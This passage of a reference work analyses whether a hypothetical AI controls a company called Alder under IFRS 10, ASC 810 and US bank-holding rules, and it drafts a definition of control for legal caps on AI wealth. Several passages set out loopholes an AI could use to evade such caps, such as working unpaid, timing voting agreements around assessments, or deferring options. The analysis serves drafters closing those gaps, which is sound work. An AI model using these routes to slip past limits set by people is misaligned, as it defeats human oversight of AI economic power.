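The main doubt is whether the AI is only an agent. Its stake would be about 9 percent of the equity, and in one of IFRS 10's examples a fund manager with a 10 percent stake is an agent. But that manager invests other people's money for them under a narrow mandate, while the AI holds the conversion right for itself and owes nothing to the shareholders whose votes it directs. The board's power to dismiss the AI gives little protection, since the AI can convert its note and elect a different board. If the shareholders had hired the AI to vote in their interests, the case for treating it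 as an agent would be much stronger.

The US answer depends on the management contract. Alder's equity is 25 percent of its assets, well above the level at which accountants presume equity is too thin, so Alder is a variable interest entity (VIE) only if its shareholders lack power over the main decisions. In an example from FASB (2015), a mutual fund's manager chooses all the investments and owns 35 percent of the shares. The fund is not a VIE on this ground, because a majority of its shareholders can replace the manager, vote on the manager's pay and change the investment strategy. PwC describes a power company that is a VIE even though a single investor owns all its shares, because a contract lets its main customer decide when the plant runs and how to operate and maintain it.

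Alder is more like the mutual fund, because its board can replace the AI and shareholders elect the board. If Alder isn't a VIE, accountants look for a majority owner, and it has none. The AI's conversion right does not make it one, since options and convertible debt generally do not count under the US voting test, as Deloitte's *Appendix G* confirms. So nobody controls Alder under ASC 810. An accountant might disagree if they gave more weight to the fact that no single shareholder can dismiss the AI.

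Suppose, however, that the contract gave the AI the final say over budgets and staff for ten years and let the board dismiss it only for fraud. Alder would then resemble the power company. The AI would have power because the board could not freely dismiss it, and its right to an eleventh of the equity could be significant. It would probably have to consolidate all of Alder, a $200 million company, in its accounts.

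The Federal Reserve's rule on control of banks and other companies (the bank rule) gives the clearest answer, because 25 percent of the votes is enough for control and a convertible note counts as already converted. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Control over securities*, a person's total also includes shares whose owner has accepted almost any restriction on them in an "agreement or understanding" with that person. The AI therefore has 50.9 percent, and would have 46 percent without the note.

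The founder also has control, with 40 percent. The percentages for the AI, the founder and the small shareholders add up to 104.9 because the unissued shares are counted only for the AI. Having two controllers is not a problem in banking, where the Federal Reserve may want to supervise both, but it affects how totals are calculated under a cap.

If the conversion price can change, the bank rule also requires an assessor to count the largest number of shares the formula could ever produce. Suppose the price followed Alder's book value and a bad year halved its equity. The note would then convert into 2 million shares, and the AI would direct 55 percent of the votes. Without a minimum price, there might be no largest number of shares to count, so the parties would have a strong reason to set a minimum price.

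### Changing one fact at a time

If Alder's board can dismiss the AI, none of the changes below gives anyone control under ASC 810. So except where the founder has a right to dismiss the AI, the US column uses the stricter contract, which can be ended only for fraud.

| Change | IFRS 10 | ASC 810, with the stricter contract | Bank rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Probably the AI | Probably the AI | The AI and the founder |
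| The law bars the AI from converting | Unclear, so nobody | Probably nobody | The AI and the founder |
| The founder alone may dismiss the AI as manager | Probably the AI | Nobody | The AI and the founder |
| The AI takes no fee | Probably the AI | Nobody, on a literal reading | The AI and the founder |
| The voting agreement is unwritten | The AI, if the assessor can prove the agreement | Probably the AI | The AI and the founder; without proof, the AI is still presumed to have control |

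A legal bar on conversion leaves the AI with 46 percent of the votes. If everyone votes, the founder can win only with more than 10 of the small shareholders' 14 percentage points. If only half of the small shareholders' votes are cast, the founder needs more than 6.5 of those 7 points. The AI would win nearly every time, but an accountant without records of past meetings might find the evidence unclear. Under IFRS 10, the AI would then not have control. In the US, the AI would be an ordinary lender holding one-thirtieth of Alder's debts, and $50 million of equity would absorb losses before the AI lost anything. Its stake is probably too small to make it the primary beneficiary.

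A cap on net wealth would not itself bar the conversion, because the AI would exchange a $5 million note for shares with the same book value. A cap on the assets an AI controls might bar the conversion, and could then exclude Alder from the total because Alder was too large.

The founder's right to dismiss the AI covers only its job, not its voting agreement or its note. After dismissal, the AI could still convert the note, elect a new board and have that board choose a manager it liked. An assessor who applied the removal shortcut in IFRS 10 to the management contract alone would miss this. The answer could change if the founder could also choose every later manager. According to the AASB's *Appendix B*, even a majority shareholder lacks power if someone else has the right to direct the relevant activities.

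In the US, the same right could mean that no one includes Alder in their accounts. PwC explains that a decision maker does not deprive the shareholders of power if a single party can replace it. Alder would then not be a VIE on that ground, and no shareholder has a majority.

Giving up the fee makes no difference under IFRS 10, because the note still provides variable returns, but it could matter under the US rule. FASB states that a decision maker does not deprive shareholders of power unless its fees are a variable interest. An AI that works for free has no fees, so on a literal reading it could keep Alder from being a VIE by refusing to be paid. An accountant might reject this reading, since the AI would still run the company and have a right to part of its equity.

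An unwritten voting agreement can count under all three tests, but someone has to prove it exists. Without proof, the assessor can attribute only 9.1 percent of the votes to the AI, and the AI would probably not have control under IFRS 10. The bank rule still applies, because the presumption about management contracts in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Rebuttable presumptions of control of a company* (2021) does not depend on votes. To rebut that presumption, the AI would have to show that somebody else made the important decisions.

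### What consolidation adds to the AI's wealth

If the assessor decides that the AI controls Alder, the assessor prepares consolidated accounts. The note cancels out in these accounts because it is an asset of the AI and a debt of Alder.

| $ million | The AI | Alder | Removing the note | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 8 | 200 | −5 | 203 |
| Debts | 0 | 150 | −5 | 145 |
| Net assets | 8 | 50 | 0 | 58 |

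Consolidated accounts divide the $58 million in net assets between the controller and the other owners, so the total alone does not show that the AI broke the $10 million limit. Paragraph B89 of the AASB text bases this division on existing ownership and generally ignores shares that someone might obtain later. The AI owns no shares in Alder, so all $50 million of Alder's equity belongs to its present shareholders and only $8 million belongs to the AI.

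Conversion would not change this. Alder's debts would fall to $145 million and its equity would rise to $55 million. The AI would own an eleventh of the equity, or $5 million, and would still have $3 million in cash.

An exception covers a party that already has access to the returns of ownership through an option or similar contract. It might apply to the Northgate AI, which received nearly all the profit of a company it could buy for $10,000. Alder's AI receives ordinary interest and an ordinary fee, so it would not qualify.

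An AI with a $10 million cap on its net wealth could therefore admit that it controls Alder and still comply. Adding an elaborate control test to such a cap achieves very little unless the drafter also changes what the cap counts.

A rise in Alder's value could still put the AI over the limit. If Alder's business were worth $230 million instead of $200 million, $85 million would remain after paying everyone except the AI. The AI could convert its note into an eleventh of that, or about $7.7 million. Its wealth at fair value would then be at least $10.7 million, even if it had no votes.

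### Six totals for the same AI

| What the cap counts | Total |
|---|---|
| The AI's own property, at book value | $8 million |
| The AI's own property, at fair value, if Alder's business is worth $230 million | At least $10.7 million |
| The AI's share of consolidated net assets | $8 million |
| The AI's cash, plus Alder's equity in proportion to the votes the AI directs after conversion | $31 million |
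| All consolidated net assets | $58 million |
| All consolidated assets | $203 million |

For a cap on what an AI can spend, the best of these measures is fair value plus any company money the AI can divert to its own purposes. For a cap on what it commands, the $203 million figure is the closest because it does not subtract debt. The $58 million figure is an awkward compromise because it includes other people's money but leaves out property bought with borrowed money.

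The one advantage of counting in proportion to votes is that small changes in voting power have small effects. Each percentage point of the votes adds about $550,000 to the AI's total. If the cap instead counts all consolidated assets, a tiny change that gives the AI control can add $195 million. But power over a company doesn't grow in proportion to votes. With 50.9 percent of the votes, the AI can usually elect the whole board, while with 10 percent it may be unable to elect anyone.

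### Limiting controlled assets

A $10 million limit on controlled assets would prevent an AI from running even a modest factory, so a drafter would probably set a higher limit than for net wealth. If the limit were $100 million, the AI would have to give up control of Alder, but it might not have to sell anything. Ending the voting agreement would leave it with a note worth 9.1 percent of the votes and a job from which an independent board could dismiss it, so it would probably no longer have control under IFRS 10.

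Double counting can happen when several parties control the same company. The AI and the founder both control Alder under the bank rule, so its $200 million would appear in two totals. This is harmless if the law uses the totals only to measure how much each AI can direct. But if an authority adds up the totals of all AI systems to find out how much of the economy they control, it should count each company once, or the sum would be misleading.

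An assessor can also count something twice within one AI's total. Adding the AI's $8 million to Alder's $200 million gives $208 million, which counts the note twice, once as the AI's asset and once in whatever Alder bought with the money. The error grows with chains of companies. Suppose an AI controls a holding company whose only asset is $60 million of shares in a debt-free company that owns a $60 million factory. Adding the two companies' assets gives $120 million, although there is only one factory. Consolidation removes these duplicates, so a cap should use its arithmetic even if the cap does not use an accounting test for control.

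US asset managers have already had a version of the problem this cap would create. Marcum (2016) explains that managers with small stakes had to consolidate funds they ran mainly for other people. Investors then struggled to see how the managers themselves were doing and preferred accounts that left the funds out, so many managers departed from the standard accounting rules to provide such accounts. According to Morgan Lewis' *Financial Reporting and the Law* (2015), FASB changed the rules to address these concerns.

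Asset managers could deal with misleading totals by publishing a second set of figures, but an AI over a legal limit would have to give up clients. A $100 million cap would stop it from managing even a fairly small pension fund, however loyal it was and however easily the trustees could dismiss it. If lawmakers don't intend that, they need to exempt managers that someone independent can remove, or set a separate limit for managed funds.

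A borrower's missed payment could put an AI lender over the limit. Suppose the AI had only its note, without the votes or the management job, and Alder missed a payment. If the loan contract let the AI replace Alder's managers, the AI's controlled assets could jump from $8 million to $203 million in one day. To avoid breaking the law, the AI might sell the note cheaply or leave incompetent managers in place. AI lenders might also charge borrowers more to cover this risk.

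Banking law has two useful protections for lenders. Restrictions on shares pledged as collateral for a genuine loan do not make the lender the controller of those shares. And under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (2021), a company that receives a bank's shares to settle a genuine debt does not become a bank holding company if it sells them within two years. A cap could give an AI lender a similar period to sell. The cap would have to exclude loans made to gain control, or an AI could lend to weak companies and run each of them for two years.

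### A draft definition of control

The following draft is this reference's own construction, and no legislature or standard-setter has adopted it.

1. An AI controls a business, account, contract or other asset if it has the practical ability to direct the decisions that matter most to it. The AI need not own the asset, use this ability or gain anything from it.
2. For a business, these decisions include setting the budget, choosing senior managers, borrowing, and selling major assets. An AI that can block the budget or the choice of chief executive has control.
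3. The assessor must count any right the AI could exercise within a year, and any power that someone else uses for the AI under an agreement or understanding, written or not. The assessor must ignore any barrier that the cap itself creates.
4. The assessor must presume control of a business if the AI can direct 25 percent of the votes, runs general operations or supplies more than half of the money. The AI may rebut the presumption with evidence.
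5. An AI does not control an asset if someone independent of it can end all of its powers over the asset at any time, without cause and without serious loss.

Clause 1 covers brokerage accounts and crypto wallets, which ASC 810 leaves out. It also covers the unpaid AI that runs a newspaper, which probably falls outside both accounting standards. Under IFRS 10, power depends on legal rights, but an AI might run a company without any, so the clause uses "practical ability" instead.

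The sentence about blocking decisions covers companies that no one is treated as controlling. Under the US voting test, a minority shareholder's right to veto ordinary budgets can stop the majority owner from consolidating a company. FASB describes this right as an ability to block actions, not to start them, so it doesn't give the minority shareholder control either. If a human owned 60 percent of a company and an AI could veto its ordinary budgets, the company could be missing from both sets of accounts, but clause 2 would count it toward the AI's total.

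The one-year period in clause 3 prevents an AI from escaping the cap by agreeing to wait a few weeks before it can exercise an option. The clause also covers binding contracts to buy shares. Under the bank rule, an option counts immediately, but a buyer who has signed a share purchase agreement doesn't control the shares until the purchase is complete. An AI could use that exception to arrange to buy most of a company months in advance without the shares counting.

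Under Clause 4, unclear evidence counts against the AI, which reverses the default in IFRS 10. US accounting has a precedent for such a presumption. If a management company's nominee owns most of the votes in a medical practice, FASB presumes that the company controls the practice. The company can rebut this by showing that others have a real say in the main decisions, but not if it has exclusive authority over those decisions.

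Clause 5 includes the words "all of its powers" because the founder has the right to dismiss Alder's AI, but dismissal would leave the AI with its votes and note. The independence requirement excludes a friend whom the AI pays to hold that right and never use it. A pension fund's manager would remain exempt if the trustees could replace it quickly and had someone else to hire.

Alder's AI would have control under this draft, and would probably keep it after each of the four changes. Even if some other law barred the conversion, the AI would direct 46 percent of the votes and run the company, and it would struggle to show that someone else was in charge.

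The draft still gets several cases wrong. It would miss a company that runs on a program its AI author can no longer change, because no important decisions remain for anyone to direct. It would also miss five AI systems that each own 20 percent of a company and need four votes to decide anything. None reaches the 25 percent threshold or can block a decision alone. Lowering the threshold to 20 percent would catch them, but it would also catch many shareholders who have little influence.

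It would also be hard to cover people who follow an AI's advice without any understanding between them, or copies of one model that vote alike because they reason alike. A test that counted every such vote would treat popular financial advisers as controlling companies they had only recommended.

Other errors run in the opposite direction. A baker might let an AI handle her orders, wages and bank account. She would be free to dismiss it but unable to manage without it for several months. Clause 5 would not exempt the AI, because dismissing it would cause her a serious loss. One bakery worth $400,000 would hardly matter, but an AI with 3,000 such clients would have $1.2 billion of controlled assets. An exemption for small businesses would help the bakers, but it would encourage AI systems to divide large businesses into small ones.

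The draft also has no rule about timing, so an AI could end a voting agreement the day before an assessment and sign it again a week later. The bank rule presumes that a company still has control if it keeps at least 15 percent of the votes and had control, through its votes or its power to choose the board, at any time in the past two years. Alder's AI would keep only 9.1 percent, so a cap that copied this rule would need a lower figure or would have to count the AI's contracts as well as its votes.
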